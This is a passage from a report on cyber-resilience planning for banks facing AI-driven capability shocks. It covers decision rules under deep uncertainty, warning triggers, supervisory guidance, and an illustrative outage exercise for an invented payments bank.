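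Trends are least useful when planning for sudden jumps. AISI fits a smooth curve to the best models at each date, which gives the average gain over time. A sixfold gain in a year could come from improvements of 16% every month or from a single jump. The doubling time is the same in both cases, but a bank might keep up with the monthly improvements and be overwhelmed by the jump. AISI cautions that its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and that the evidence does not show when AI will reach any given threshold.

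Test results also don't translate directly into real work. Faisal relays a comparison by the investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At an 80% success rate, their models' horizons on real tasks were about 16 minutes and nine minutes, while extrapolations from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long. The gap is probably smaller for writing exploits, because models do best on work they can check, and an exploit either works or it doesn't. The trend is a weaker guide to how well models can stay hidden inside a bank, which takes more judgement.

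### The chance that the shock comes first

A bank that can't name a date can still work with a rate. Let *h* be the average number of capability shocks reaching attackers each month, and *L* the number of months the bank needs to prepare. If *h* is constant, the chance that a shock comes before the bank is ready is

1 − exp(−*hL*)

The term exp(−*hL*) is the chance of getting through the whole period without a shock. If the period is split into *n* equal slices, the chance of no shock in one slice is about 1 − *hL*/*n*. The chance of no shock in any slice is then about (1 − *hL*/*n*)^*n*, which approaches exp(−*hL*) as the slices get shorter.

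Suppose *h* is 0.05, or one shock every 20 months on average. A bank that needs 12 months to prepare has a 45% chance of being too late, and one that needs six months has a 26% chance. Half of all waits are shorter than 14 months, but a few very long ones pull up the average. A manager who hears only the 20-month average might therefore overestimate how likely a 12-month project is to finish in time.

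Cutting a month from a bank's programme lowers the chance of being late by more when the programme is already short. Going from 12 months to 11 lowers it by 2.8 percentage points, and going from six to five lowers it by 3.8.

The weak point is *h*, which nobody can measure well. Suppose a planner counts the spring models as one shock and the Astra models as another, making two in the 24 months since late 2024. The estimated rate is then 0.083 a month. But with only two events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.30, which puts the chance of a shock within 12 months anywhere from 11% to 97%. The planner would also have to decide whether either event counts as a shock for this bank.

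Treating *h* as uncertain is more honest. Suppose a planner thinks *h* is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.10. The chance of a shock within 12 months is 21% at the lower rate and 70% at the higher one, so the overall chance is 46%. Averaging the two rates first gives 0.06 and a chance of 51%, which is too high.

| Preparation time | Averaging the two chances | Averaging the two rates |
|---|---|---|
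| 6 months | 28% | 30% |
| 12 months | 46% | 51% |
| 24 months | 65% | 76% |

The second method overstates the danger because the chance of a shock can't rise above 100%. At the high rate, a shock within 24 months is already 91% likely, so raising that rate further would add little, while lowering the low rate would still make a large difference. At 12 months the overstatement is five points, far less than the difference between 21% and 70%, so a board should see those two figures as well as the 46%.

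A bank that is uncertain about *h* can also learn from whether shocks occur. If it knew the rate, a year without a shock would not change its estimate of the chance of one in the next year. Because it does not, 12 months without a shock should raise its confidence in the lower rate, 0.02, from 50% to 72%, and reduce its estimate of the chance of a shock in the following 12 months from 46% to 35%. The reduction should be smaller in practice, because a theft can go unnoticed. If a shock came almost immediately, the estimated chance of another within 12 months would rise to 62%.

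### Clusters and rising rates

Capability gains arrive unevenly. In April AISI evaluated both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and Bailey described GPT-5.5 as a step change too. If shocks came independently at a rate of 0.05 a month, the chance of a second within a month of the first would be only about 5%. Developers compete and use similar methods and chips, so it is not surprising when their models improve at about the same time.

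If model releases are clustered, a project's risk can depend heavily on its start date, even when the yearly risk is unchanged. Suppose important models come out only in April and November, and each round has a 26% chance of producing a shock that reaches attackers at once. The chance of at least one shock in a year is still 45%. A three-month project faces no risk if it starts in May, but a 26% risk if it starts in March. The constant-rate formula gives 14% for both.

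AI model releases tend to cluster, so a bank could avoid replacing its payments software during a busy release season. Relying on the calendar for anything more would be risky, because developers can change their plans without telling anyone. Clustering also means a second shock may come while the bank is still dealing with the first, so an exercise could introduce a second new model two weeks after the first.

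The rate of AI progress may also be rising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's range was 1.3 to three times, and it thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration.

When the rate changes over time, the planner replaces *hL* with the sum of the monthly rates. If the rate rises steadily from 0.05 to 0.10 over a year, the sum is 0.9 and the chance of a shock is 59%, compared with 45% at a constant 0.05. Faster progress does not necessarily produce proportionally more shocks, because some new models will help defenders adapt faster.

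### An inequality from quantum planning

Banks already plan for another technology without an arrival date. A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects financial data, and nobody knows when one will exist. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for whether an organisation is starting too late. It is in trouble if

*x* + *y* > *z*

where *x* is the number of years its data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years it needs to move to new encryption, and *z* is the number of years until the machine exists.

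Suppose a bank must keep records secret for ten years, needs five years to change its encryption, and expects a machine that can break its current encryption in 12 years. Ten plus five is more than 12, so the bank is late. An attacker can copy encrypted records now and wait. Anything the bank encrypts the old way between years two and five will still be sensitive when the machine arrives, and an attacker who has copied it will be able to read it.

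The test works even with a rough estimate of *z*, which is useful because estimates keep changing. Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) cites two articles from March that suggest a quantum computer could break some encryption with far fewer resources than researchers had thought. The bank expected the AI risk to develop over one to three years and the quantum risk over the medium to long term.

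For AI, the bank can compare the time it needs with the time attackers need. It is exposed if

*n* + *a* > *w*

where *n* is the time it takes to notice a new capability, *a* is the time it takes to adapt, and *w* is the time until attackers have it, all counted from the model's release. The bank's warning time is *w* − *n*, the time it has left to act once it has noticed.

AISI's open-weight lag of four to seven months gives a working value for *w*. Suppose the bank takes one month to notice, which covers waiting for independent tests and getting a decision from its managers. The next table shows how many months the bank is then exposed.

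| When attackers get the capability | Bank adapts in nine months | Bank adapts in three months |
|---|---|---|
| Two months before release, by theft | 12 | 6 |
| In the first week, through a leak | Almost 10 | Almost 4 |
| Four months after release | 6 | 0 |
| Seven months after release | 3 | 0, with three months to spare |

The slower bank is exposed in every case, so a better estimate of the lag would not change its decision to speed up. Noticing a release sooner also helps, and takes little effort if the bank has agreed on triggers in advance, but even noticing it on the first day would save only one month.

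Starting before the release saves much more. Suppose the bank begins a 12-month programme today, important models come out at a rate of 0.05 a month, and attackers get each one *w* months later. The bank is late only if a release comes in the first 12 − *w* months, and the chance of that is

1 − exp(−0.05 × (12 − *w*))

The chance is 45% if attackers get the model at once, 33% with a lag of four months, and 22% with a lag of seven months. An extra month of lag helps the bank exactly as much as finishing the programme a month sooner, but the bank controls only the length of the programme. The calculation assumes the bank can do the work without knowing the details of the next model. It can protect backups and practise recovery without them, but it cannot repair a flaw before someone finds it.

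### Where the comparison fails

Mosca's test includes the years that data must stay secret, because changing the encryption later doesn't protect copies that attackers have already taken. For most AI-enabled attacks, a late fix still works. If a bank installs a patch two months late, it is exposed for those two months, but the patch then blocks further attacks through that flaw. The patch doesn't remove an attacker who has already got in, so the bank also has to search for intruders.

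A bank can also finish changing its encryption, since replacement standards exist, but it has to keep adapting to AI because another model will always follow. If shocks come every six months and the bank takes ten months to adapt to each in turn, it falls four months further behind every time. It then needs measures that work against several generations of models, and it has to define "adapted" as something it can test, such as rebuilding its payments system within 30 hours after an intruder destroys it.

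AI also affects both sides of the inequality. A better AI model might help a bank test patches and so shorten *a*, whereas a quantum computer would not help it change its encryption. The gain depends on the bank getting the model before attackers do, and export controls or a restricted release could prevent that.

*w* is different for each attacker. The open-weight lag is a good guide to *w* for a criminal group that waits for a free model, but a poor one for some other attackers. A state might steal the original model on the day its developer finishes training it, and a less ambitious criminal might already have a model good enough to break into a badly defended bank. The bank should therefore work through the inequality separately for each kind of attacker it is worried about.

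## Choosing preparations when neither date nor size is known

A bank that has compared its preparation time with the attackers' timetable still has to decide how much to spend, and on what. Its managers usually can't agree on the odds of each kind of shock, so they can't multiply each cost by its probability and pick the plan that is cheapest on average.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, call this deep uncertainty. They define it as a situation in which analysts do not know, or decision-makers cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the outcomes are or how to value them. For instance, a bank's engineers may disagree about whether an intruder could reach the backups, and nobody has a good estimate of how often shocks come. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* uses a wider definition that also covers decisions people make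 over time while the system responds to them. This definition fits cyber attacks well because attackers change their methods when banks improve their defences.

### Regret

Suppose a bank can wait until something goes wrong, choose a trigger in advance and start preparing when it fires, or prepare now. The next table gives invented total costs for each plan in millions of pounds, including preparation and damage.

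| | Mild shock | Middling shock | Severe shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 5 | 40 | 200 |
| Acting on a trigger | 10 | 25 | 90 |
| Preparing now | 22 | 27 | 45 |

Each plan is cheapest for one size of shock. The statistician L. J. Savage suggested in 1951 that a decision-maker in this position could compare regrets. The regret of plan *x* in scenario *i* is its cost minus the cost of the best plan for that scenario:

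*R*ᵢ(*x*) = *C*ᵢ(*x*) − min *C*ᵢ

| | Mild | Middling | Severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 15 | 155 | 155 |
| Acting on a trigger | 5 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Preparing now | 17 | 2 | 0 | 17 |

The minimax regret rule picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which here is preparing now. The bank has to supply a list of plans, a list of scenarios and a cost for every combination, but no probabilities. The result is one plan and the most it could cost the bank beyond the cheapest plan for the scenario that occurs.

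A simpler rule is to pick the plan with the lowest worst-case cost. It also favours preparing now in this example, but it can lead to bad choices. Suppose the bank adds to its scenarios a national disaster that costs it £500 million if it waits, £498 million if it acts on a trigger and £499 million if it prepares now. Under the simpler rule, the bank would switch to the trigger to save £1 million in the disaster, although preparing now saves £45 million in a severe shock. The regret rule would still favour preparing now, because the regrets in the disaster are at most £2 million. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate economics, describes rules based on the worst outcome as often too conservative.

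Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, compared the two rules on random costs, with two equally likely scenarios and three possible decisions. The regret rule's average cost was about 4% lower. They also report that Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret to choose which network reinforcements to start each year.

### How much depends on the severe case

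The bank can check the result by bringing probabilities back in. Let *p* be the chance that the shock is severe, and split the rest evenly between mild and middling. Preparing now costs £7 million more than acting on a trigger, on average, in the two smaller shocks, and £45 million less in the severe one. It is therefore cheaper on average when

45*p* > 7(1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is above about 13%. Waiting is always dearer than acting on a trigger under this split. Lempert and colleagues recommend this kind of check, which finds how far the probabilities would have to move to change the decision. A board that could never agree on a figure for *p* may still agree that it is well above 13%.

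But somebody made up the £90 million that acting on a trigger costs in the severe case. Changing only that number gives these results:

| Severe-case cost of acting on a trigger | Preparing now has the lowest average cost if *p* is above | Minimax regret favours |
|---|---|---|
| £60m | 32% | Acting on a trigger |
| £90m | 13% | Preparing now |
| £150m | 6% | Preparing now |

If the planner leaves out the severe case, the largest regrets are 15 for waiting, 5 for acting on a trigger and 17 for preparing now, so preparing now falls from first place to last. Deleting the middling case leaves the largest regrets unchanged. The planner no longer needs arbitrary probabilities, but a few arbitrary scenarios determine the answer, which is Anderson and Zachary's main criticism of the method.

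The best remedy is to base the severe case on something the bank can measure. If nearly all of the £90 million comes from a 15-day outage at £6 million a day, a recovery test can show whether 15 days is right. If recovery takes ten days in the test, the cost falls to about £60 million and the trigger becomes the better plan under the regret rule.

Another odd property of regret is that a rejected option can change the choice among the others. Suppose a supplier offers to pay the bank to move its payments to an untested platform. The bank would gain £30 million in a mild shock but lose £60 million in a middling one and £250 million in a severe one. The offer's largest regret is £205 million, so the bank turns it down. But the offer also improves the best outcome available in a mild shock, which raises the largest regret of preparing to £52 million. The largest regret of acting on a trigger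 stays at £45 million, so the bank switches to the trigger. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms bidding for work could exploit this. They also prove that a regret rule without this problem is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities, so a bank can't avoid probabilities entirely and stay consistent.

As a compromise, they suggest using whatever weak statements about probability people accept. Managers might agree only that a severe shock is no more likely than a middling one. The bank then calculates each plan's average regret under the least favourable probabilities that fit this statement. Preparing now still has the lower regret, at 17 against 22.5 for acting on a trigger. If the managers agree that a severe shock is at most half as likely as a middling one, acting on a trigger has the lower regret, at 15 against 17. That margin seems to me too small to settle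 a budget, but the managers can see that their choice depends on how much less likely they think a severe shock is than a middling one.

### Testing plans against many futures

Three scenarios are few enough for one of them to decide everything. Robust decision making, the method that Lempert and colleagues developed at the research organisation RAND, uses hundreds to millions. Analysts have to supply four things:

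- the uncertainties that the decision-maker can't control
- the actions available
- a model of how actions and uncertainties produce results
- the measures by which different people would judge those results

A computer then simulates each plan in many different futures and calculates the plan's regret in each. The analysts pick a plan with small regret in most of them, search for the futures where it does badly, change the plan and test it again. They end up with a plan that performs reasonably well across many futures and a description of the ones in which it fails.

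A bank might vary how soon attackers get an AI model, how far an intruder gets and how long suppliers take to recover. Trying ten values for each gives 1,000 futures. The bank might find that acting on a trigger fails mainly when attackers get the model within four months, and it would then know what to fix. The results depend on the simulation's assumptions, though. If the simulation assumes that backups always work, the bank won't find the futures in which they fail.

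In their example of economic growth and the environment over a century, Lempert and colleagues found that no fixed strategy was robust. The plans that did better changed in response to new information.

### Plans that change along the way

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) develops a method for designing such plans and tries it on water management in the Rhine delta. Planners supply their objectives, a list of possible actions and scenarios that unfold over time. For each action, they find the tipping point, where it no longer meets the objectives, and the "sell-by date", when it reaches that point in each scenario. The result resembles a metro map, showing which actions can follow which and the costs and side effects of each route.

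Suppose a bank receives 200 flaws a month and can repair 400. Its present arrangements reach their tipping point when the inflow hits 400. If the inflow doubles every 12 months, the sell-by date is a year away, and if it doubles every four months, it is four months away. The next action on the map, automated patch testing, takes six months to install. The bank therefore has to start when the inflow reaches

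400 ÷ 2^(6/*D*)

where *D* is the doubling time in months. With a 12-month doubling time the answer is about 283 flaws a month, so the bank can wait and watch. With a four-month doubling time it is about 141, which the bank has already passed. A trigger set at the tipping point itself would fire six months late in both cases.

Haasnoot and colleagues say that the sell-by date need only be roughly right, and give the example of a tipping point 40 to 60 years away. A bank whose estimates range from four to 12 months has less room for error. They also concede that nobody can prove in the short term that a planning method works, and conclude only that theirs deserves more testing and use.

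### What waiting is worth

Waiting can be the right choice if the bank will learn something useful in the meantime and can't recover what it spends. Lempert and colleagues mention real options analysis, which values the flexibility to wait using tools first developed for financial options.

Suppose a bank can buy a £12 million security tool that would prevent £50 million of damage from a type of attack that has a 40% chance of becoming common. Buying now gives an average gain of £8 million (40% of £50 million, minus £12 million). If the bank waits six months to find out whether the attack becomes common, it avoids a wasted purchase 60% of the time, which saves £7.2 million on average. But if the attack becomes common, the bank suffers £6 million of damage before the tool is ready, which costs £2.4 million on average. The option to wait is worth the difference, £4.8 million.

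If the tool takes so long to install that the delay would cost £30 million instead of £6 million, waiting costs £12 million on average and the bank should buy now. To calculate the value of waiting, the bank needs the price, the cost of delay, an idea of what it will learn and when, and some probabilities. Because the probabilities are in doubt, the break-even probability is more useful than that value. Waiting is better unless the attack is more than 67% likely to become common if delay costs £6 million, or more than 29% likely if delay costs £30 million.

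Uncertainty alone is no reason to wait, although *Low-regret Pathways for the Energy Transition under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that it can lead decision-makers to postpone investments. A bank that postpones without deciding what it is waiting to learn has chosen the option in the first row of the cost table, which costs £200 million in the severe case.

### What to watch

A trigger needs an indicator the bank can observe and an action that makes sense when the indicator moves. The levels in this table are invented.

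| Indicator | Example trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog growth | Urgent flaws would take more than 30 days to clear | Borrow engineers and pause other software changes |
| Time from disclosure to exploit | Attackers hit half of newly exploited flaws within a day | Disconnect exposed systems until they are patched |
| Simulated networks | A model beats a network that has active defenders | Rerun the recovery test with an intruder nobody noticed |
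| Open-weight releases | A downloadable model matches the one that beat the network | Staff the monitoring team at night and search for intruders |

The backlog is the only one of these that measures the bank's own position, and the bank can check it every day. The time needed to clear the backlog is a better measure than the number of flaws, because it also reflects the team's spare capacity. Software makers release many patches on fixed days, so the bank should compare each day's figure with the figure at the same point in earlier months.

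Security companies count the time from disclosure to exploit in different ways, so a bank should stay with one company's series. The figures are also noisy. Suppose attackers normally hit 36% of exploited flaws within a day of disclosure, and the series covers 43 such flaws a quarter. The trigger in the table would fire by chance in about 3% of quarters. But if the true share rose to 50%, the trigger would miss the change in about half of quarters. A lower trigger level would catch more real changes but cause more false alarms.

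Tests on simulated networks give earlier warning because the UK AI Security Institute can run them on a model before attackers have it. A trigger tied to the institute's Zero Energy network has already fired, so the bank needs a harder test to watch next. It can also watch the cost of an attack, which the Bank for International Settlements estimates can be as little as $50 to $100 with cheaper models.

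An open-weight release is the easiest of these events to observe, but it usually comes last.

### Setting the level

An action that costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L* if a shock follows is worth taking when the chance of a shock is above *C*/*L*. Pausing other software changes might cost £1 million and prevent £20 million of damage, so the bank should do it if the chance of a shock is above 5%. Moving payments to a backup platform might cost £15 million and prevent the same damage, so it is worth doing only if the chance is above 75%.

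At the earlier illustrative rate of one shock every 20 months, the chance of a shock in any quarter is 14%. Suppose an indicator fires in 80% of quarters with a shock and in 10% of those without. The chance of a shock rises to 56% when the indicator fires and falls to about 3.5% when it doesn't. One firing therefore justifies the pause but not the move. If a second, independent indicator with the same record also fired, the chance would rise to 91%, which would justify both. In practice, two indicators often respond to the same new model, so the second would raise the chance by less than this.

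Actions that take little money or effort should therefore have sensitive triggers, and staff should expect false alarms. If a bank treats each false alarm as somebody's mistake, its managers will soon start arguing that the threshold hasn't really been crossed.

### Who acts, and when to stop

Each trigger needs a named person with the authority and budget to act, and a deputy for nights and holidays. The action should go ahead unless a senior manager stops it and records why. If a committee has to approve it first, the bank will lose part of its warning time to scheduling a meeting.

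Some decisions are too unpleasant to leave until a sudden capability gain happens. For example, banks may have to decide whether to cut testing when critical patches pile up, according to the ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026). A bank can decide beforehand which systems may be patched after a shorter test and who may order this.

Not every trigger should start an emergency response. Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response: actions that protect the existing plan, actions that adjust it, actions that take advantage of good news, and a full reassessment when the plan's main assumptions have failed. Plans should include triggers for good news and assign someone to watch for it, such as a new model that halves the time a bank needs to test patches.

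The bank also needs a rule for ending emergency measures. If the backlog trigger turns on and off at the same 30-day threshold, small changes in the backlog could start and stop the measures every week. The bank might instead stop them only when the clearing time has stayed below ten days for eight weeks. This kind of rule won't work when the trigger is an open-weight release, because nobody can withdraw the model. In that case, the emergency measures should end when permanent ones replace them, for example when the bank has hired a night shift and no longer relies on overtime. Setting a review date, say 90 days after the trigger fires, makes it less likely that temporary measures will continue until the staff are exhausted.

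### Do triggers fire too late?

One objection to triggers is that they leave too little time. The bank in the earlier example had three months' warning and a nine-month programme, so it would finish six months late if it waited for the trigger. Waiting for official reviews could add to the delay, because the ESRB plans to reassess the risk only once a quarter. A bank that relied on those reviews could take three months to react to a new model instead of one month.

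The objection is right about the programme as a whole, but few programmes have to start all at once. The bank can list the steps and compare the time each one takes with the warning time it expects to have. The times here are illustrative.

| Step | Time needed | With three months' warning |
|---|---|---|
| Replace an unsupported login system | 9 months | Start now |
| Change supplier contracts | 6 months | Start now |
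| Separate backups from the main network | 4 months | Start now |
| Add night shifts to the monitoring team | 1 month | Wait for the trigger |
| Pause other software changes | 1 day | Wait for the trigger |

Suppose this mixed plan costs £15 million in a mild shock, £26 million in a middling one and £52 million in a severe one. Its regrets are then £10 million, £1 million and £7 million, so its largest regret is well below the £17 million for preparing now. It also has the lowest average cost if the chance of a severe shock is between about 7% and 36%. These figures are also invented, but that range is wide, and most of the boards that could not agree on a probability would probably have guesses within it.

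If someone steals the model and nobody notices, the bank gets no warning. The slow steps will already be under way, though, so the night shifts will be one month late instead of the whole programme being nine months late. The plan also depends on each fast step being as fast as it assumes, which the bank can check by starting the step once on an ordinary day and timing it.

### Measures that help in every scenario

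The slow steps are easier to justify when they don't depend on which shock comes.

| Measure | AI-enabled attack | Faulty patch | Power failure at a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised recovery | Rebuilds what the intruder destroyed | Restores the last working version | Moves the service elsewhere |
| Inventory of software and suppliers | Locates every copy of a flawed component | Locates every machine with the patch | Identifies the services affected |
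| Network separation | Slows the intruder | Contains the fault, if zones update separately | Little help |
| AI repair tool from one developer | Speeds up repairs while access lasts | May help find the fault | Little help |

Recovery capacity and inventories help in all three columns. Network separation helps in every attack scenario, regardless of how good the attacker's model is or how they got it, but it won't keep a data centre running. The AI tool might be the best purchase of the four if the bank keeps its access, but close to worthless if the developer withdraws the model during an attack, so it suits a short contract with a trigger for renewal.

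A measure that helps in every scenario can still cost too much. The strictest test is whether it pays for itself in the mild case. Suppose that once a month someone announces a flaw in a common component, and ten people spend five days finding out where the bank uses it. At £500 per person per day, those searches cost £300,000 a year. An inventory of components that cuts the work by 90% saves £270,000 a year, so it is worth paying £200,000 a year for it even if no attack ever comes. Replacing a login system rarely passes this test, so the bank usually has to justify it by the severe case, whose timing and size are unknown.

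Network separation also costs staff time when they move between zones, and engineers may struggle to restore a service if a barrier keeps them from the tools they need. A recovery test with the barriers in place would reveal this second problem.

### What authorities asked for

On 7 July 2026 Claudia Buch, chair of the European Central Bank's Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of the large banks the ECB supervises directly. *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026) asked each of them for an action plan by 31 October, with concrete measures, resources, responsibilities and dates. Buch described the change in cyber threats as a long-term shift.

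For the short term, Buch wanted banks to patch faster and at larger scale, improve monitoring, check their suppliers' readiness and protect internet-facing systems first. The structural measures included replacing old technology, dividing networks into separate zones and strengthening recovery. Buch also wanted banks to keep accurate inventories and assume that attackers will get through the outer defences. The suggested exercises covered fast, high-volume attacks, destructive attacks, unknown flaws and the loss of a cloud provider.

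This list overlaps heavily with the measures that help in every scenario, which is sensible when the supervisor doesn't know what is coming either. The ECB also moved the deadline for its annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 to make room for the work. It intended to compare the plans and share its conclusions with the banks.

Buch asked banks to update the metrics and tolerance thresholds in their risk frameworks, including those for more frequent patching, but did not ask for triggers that would change the plan itself. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks after the deadline. A bank with triggers could have checked them to see whether the new model changed its plan, while a bank whose plan contained only dates would have had to decide without criteria set in advance.

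Dividing measures into short-term and structural also carries the risk that a busy bank will read this as an order of work and put off the structural measures, which take longest and so need to start earliest. Buch applied that reasoning to quantum computing, writing that the move to new encryption may take longer but "must start now". It also applies to a login system that takes nine months to replace.

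## A scenario exercise worked through for a payments bank

Fernley Bank is an invented bank with 800,000 customers. It hosts its systems with one cloud provider and buys its payments software from one supplier, which also serves 11 other banks. Every figure for Fernley, its supplier and the attack is illustrative, and a real bank would use its own.

The exercise starts on day zero, when an attack stops Fernley's payments. Day zero has no set date, so the team works through the attack as if it happened now, in six months and in 18 months, changing only which preparations Fernley would have finished by then.

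### The service and its limit

Fernley chooses to test outgoing customer payments and sets the service's impact tolerance, the longest disruption it will accept, at 48 hours. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and PRA joint publication* (2025) reports that the most mature firms also consider the value and volume of payments, the critical activities and the users affected. Fernley therefore counts the service as disrupted until the bank can process at least 80% of its usual number of payments, using records it has checked.

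Using a percentage means that a partial outage counts. During a three-day outage at Barclays, 56% of online payments failed, according to Finextra's *Monzo develops backup bank to cover outages*.

Fernley also records how long customers have no service at all, because a basic backup service could help them long before the main one returns.

### What the payments depend on

The team follows one payment from a customer's phone to the recipient's bank and lists every system it passes through. The login system, the payments software, the nightly backups and the phone system for customer calls all turn out to be on one network at the cloud provider. The phone system is easy to overlook. During a two-hour outage at Monzo, a UK app-based bank, one customer said the phone lines seemed to be down too (American Banker's *Two-hour outage hits Monzo banking services*).

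The map also has to show the order of repairs. The FCA has warned that poor mapping of dependencies can leave firms with misaligned recovery times. Fernley's supplier promises to reinstall the payments software in 10 hours, but it can't start until Fernley has rebuilt the login system, which takes 12 hours, so the full recovery takes 22 hours.

The FCA's *Frontier AI cyber resilience* suggests asking key suppliers how they are preparing for AI-enabled discovery of flaws and a larger volume of patches. Fernley also asks how many clients the supplier could help at once, and the answer is three, for eight hours each.

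### Three sizes of shock and two speeds of spread

Fernley describes the size of the shock by what an attacker with the new AI model can do to it:

- In a small shock, the intruder encrypts the payments software.
- In a medium shock, the intruder also steals an administrator's password and destroys the login system.
- In a large shock, the intruder also destroys everything else on the main network, including the nightly backups.

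This way the team doesn't have to translate a model's test scores into hours of outage. The Zero Energy results already make the medium shock credible, although nobody was defending that network.

How soon attackers get the model determines how many banks besides Fernley they hit. If they get it months after its release, most of the supplier's clients have had time to patch, and the attackers hit only Fernley. If the model leaks, they hit all 12 clients on the same day. The supplier works on three banks at a time, for eight hours each, so Fernley, tenth in the queue, waits 24 hours.

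### The timeline

The exercise starts at hour 0, which is 4 p.m. on a Thursday, the day before many customers' payday. A facilitator gives the team each new fact only at its scheduled hour. The next table sets out the scenario, a medium shock that spreads fast, with a faulty patch and doubtful data added.

| Hour (illustrative) | What the team learns | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Payments are failing | Starts investigating |
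| 2 | All 12 clients are calling the supplier | Joins the queue in tenth place |
| 6 | An intruder has destroyed the login system | Disconnects from the central payment system and rebuilds the logins |
| 18 | The logins work | Waits for the supplier |
| 26 | The supplier's engineers are free | Rebuilds the payments software with an emergency patch |
| 36 | The patch makes the software reject one payment in ten | Removes the patch and blocks outside access to the flawed component |
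| 44 | The software works | Restores payment records from the nightly backup |
| 50 | 4,000 payments don't match the central system's records | Traces the mismatches |
| 62 | The records agree | Runs final checks |
| 70 | The checks are clean | Asks to reconnect |
| 74 | The central payment system agrees | Restarts payments |

Fernley passes its limit at hour 48, on Saturday afternoon, and payments return 26 hours later.

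When the team decides to disconnect at hour 6, it may not notice at first that this cuts the connection Fernley had planned to use for sending its most urgent payments by hand. The toolkit annexed to the Bank of England's findings from its 2024 cyber stress test lists disconnection first among the barriers to manual processing. Fernley could avoid the problem by agreeing a reduced connection with the payment system's operator beforehand.

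At hour 36 the team has to choose between installing a patch that breaks payments and running software with a known flaw. Financial Institutions News' *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026) reports that, under the June 2026 guidance from CMORG, the partnership between the authorities and the industry, firms should agree emergency repair procedures in advance and use other protective measures when they can't patch at once. CMORG also wants a firm's risk appetite to explicitly support fast repair decisions, including the trade-off with keeping services available. Fernley's risk appetite might let the head of payments run unpatched software for up to 72 hours if the security team has blocked outside access to the flaw, so that nobody has to find an executive willing to approve it at 4 a.m. on a Saturday.

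The wider aim of the guidance is to speed up repairs, which CMORG says may have to take days or even hours instead of weeks, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). Fernley can use the exercise to find out which step would prevent it from working that fast.

The mismatched records at hour 50 cause a 12-hour delay because staff compare them largely by hand. After the Bank's 2022 test, Breeden and Mackinnon urged firms to build and test tools for this before an incident, and expected payment systems to be key sources of clean data.

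The four hours for reconnecting are probably the least reliable figure in the timeline. Participants in the 2024 test acknowledged that getting outside assurance that it was safe to reconnect might take longer than their whole tolerance. If it took Fernley a day, the outage would last 94 hours.

The restart doesn't end the disruption either. Fernley normally handles 20,000 payments an hour, so up to 1.48 million are waiting by hour 74. If it can process 30,000 an hour, it can use the spare 10,000 to clear the queue in another 148 hours, just over six days. Throughout that time the bank is processing more than 80% of its normal volume, so the delay doesn't count against the tolerance.

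### Results if day zero is now

The team repeats the calculation for the other sizes and speeds, with and without the faulty patch and the doubtful data.

| Outage in hours (illustrative) | Slow spread | Fast spread | Slow, with bad patch and data | Fast, with bad patch and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shock | 34 | 54 | 54 | 74 |
| Medium shock | 46 | 54 | 66 | 74 |
| Large shock | 80 | 88 | 100 | 108 |

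With fast spread, the small and medium shocks cause equally long outages because Fernley waits for the supplier until hour 26 in both. The medium shock, unlike the small one, also requires Fernley to rebuild its login system, but it finishes that by hour 18. The outage lasts 34 hours longer in a large shock than in a medium one because Fernley has to use a week-old offline copy and reconstruct the payments made since.

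The Bank's toolkit also contains a list of "severity amplifiers", which designers can use to vary a scenario without running the whole test again. They include the length, timing and scale of the disruption, its cause, market conditions, media coverage and a failed attempt at a fix. Suppose the cloud provider locks Fernley's account for the first 24 hours while it looks for intruders. Fernley would then start rebuilding at hour 24 instead of hour 6, and a small shock with slow spread would cause an outage of 52 hours instead of 34. Moving hour 0 to Friday evening would leave every figure in the table unchanged, but most of the wages would have arrived before the attack.

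Another of the Bank's tools helps the team trace the consequences outside the technology department. Firms use it to group warning signs into financial, operational and confidence effects, and arrange them in a "route to financial instability". Fernley's route might start with wages that don't arrive on Friday. Customers then quickly move their savings, other banks ask Fernley for more collateral before they trade with it, and Fernley has to sell bonds at a poor price to raise cash. Fernley is too small to destabilise the financial system alone, but twelve banks selling bonds in the same week would be more serious. That is a reason to invite the treasury team, who would see the requests for collateral first.

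The treasury team also has to find money for customers who can't reach theirs. If a quarter of them each need a £100 emergency loan, Fernley has to lend £20 million. In the 2024 test, the firms providing services could offer credit, but did not know enough about their clients' needs to be sure of meeting them in a longer incident.

### Working backwards to the smallest shock

Fernley next runs a short reverse stress test, looking for the mildest events that would push an outage past 48 hours. It starts with the small shock, which causes a 34-hour outage on its own, and adds as little as possible.

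| Added to a small shock | Outage in hours (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Nine banks ahead in the supplier's queue | 54 |
| Six banks ahead and a faulty patch | 54 |
| Three banks ahead and doubtful data | 50 |
| A faulty patch and doubtful data, with no queue | 54 |

None of these needs an especially capable attacker. The queue is the most useful finding because Fernley can negotiate with the supplier about it this week.

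### Rebuilding from nothing and standing in

Fernley could also adopt the two recovery options that the Bank of England raised in July: a "bare metal" rebuild on empty machines in an isolated environment, and a stand-in facility for minimum service. MITRE (2023), a US non-profit research organisation, distinguishes between them. Its definition of clean-slate recovery covers rebuilding essential functions from bare metal to a "minimally viable" state, but excludes switching to a standby system.

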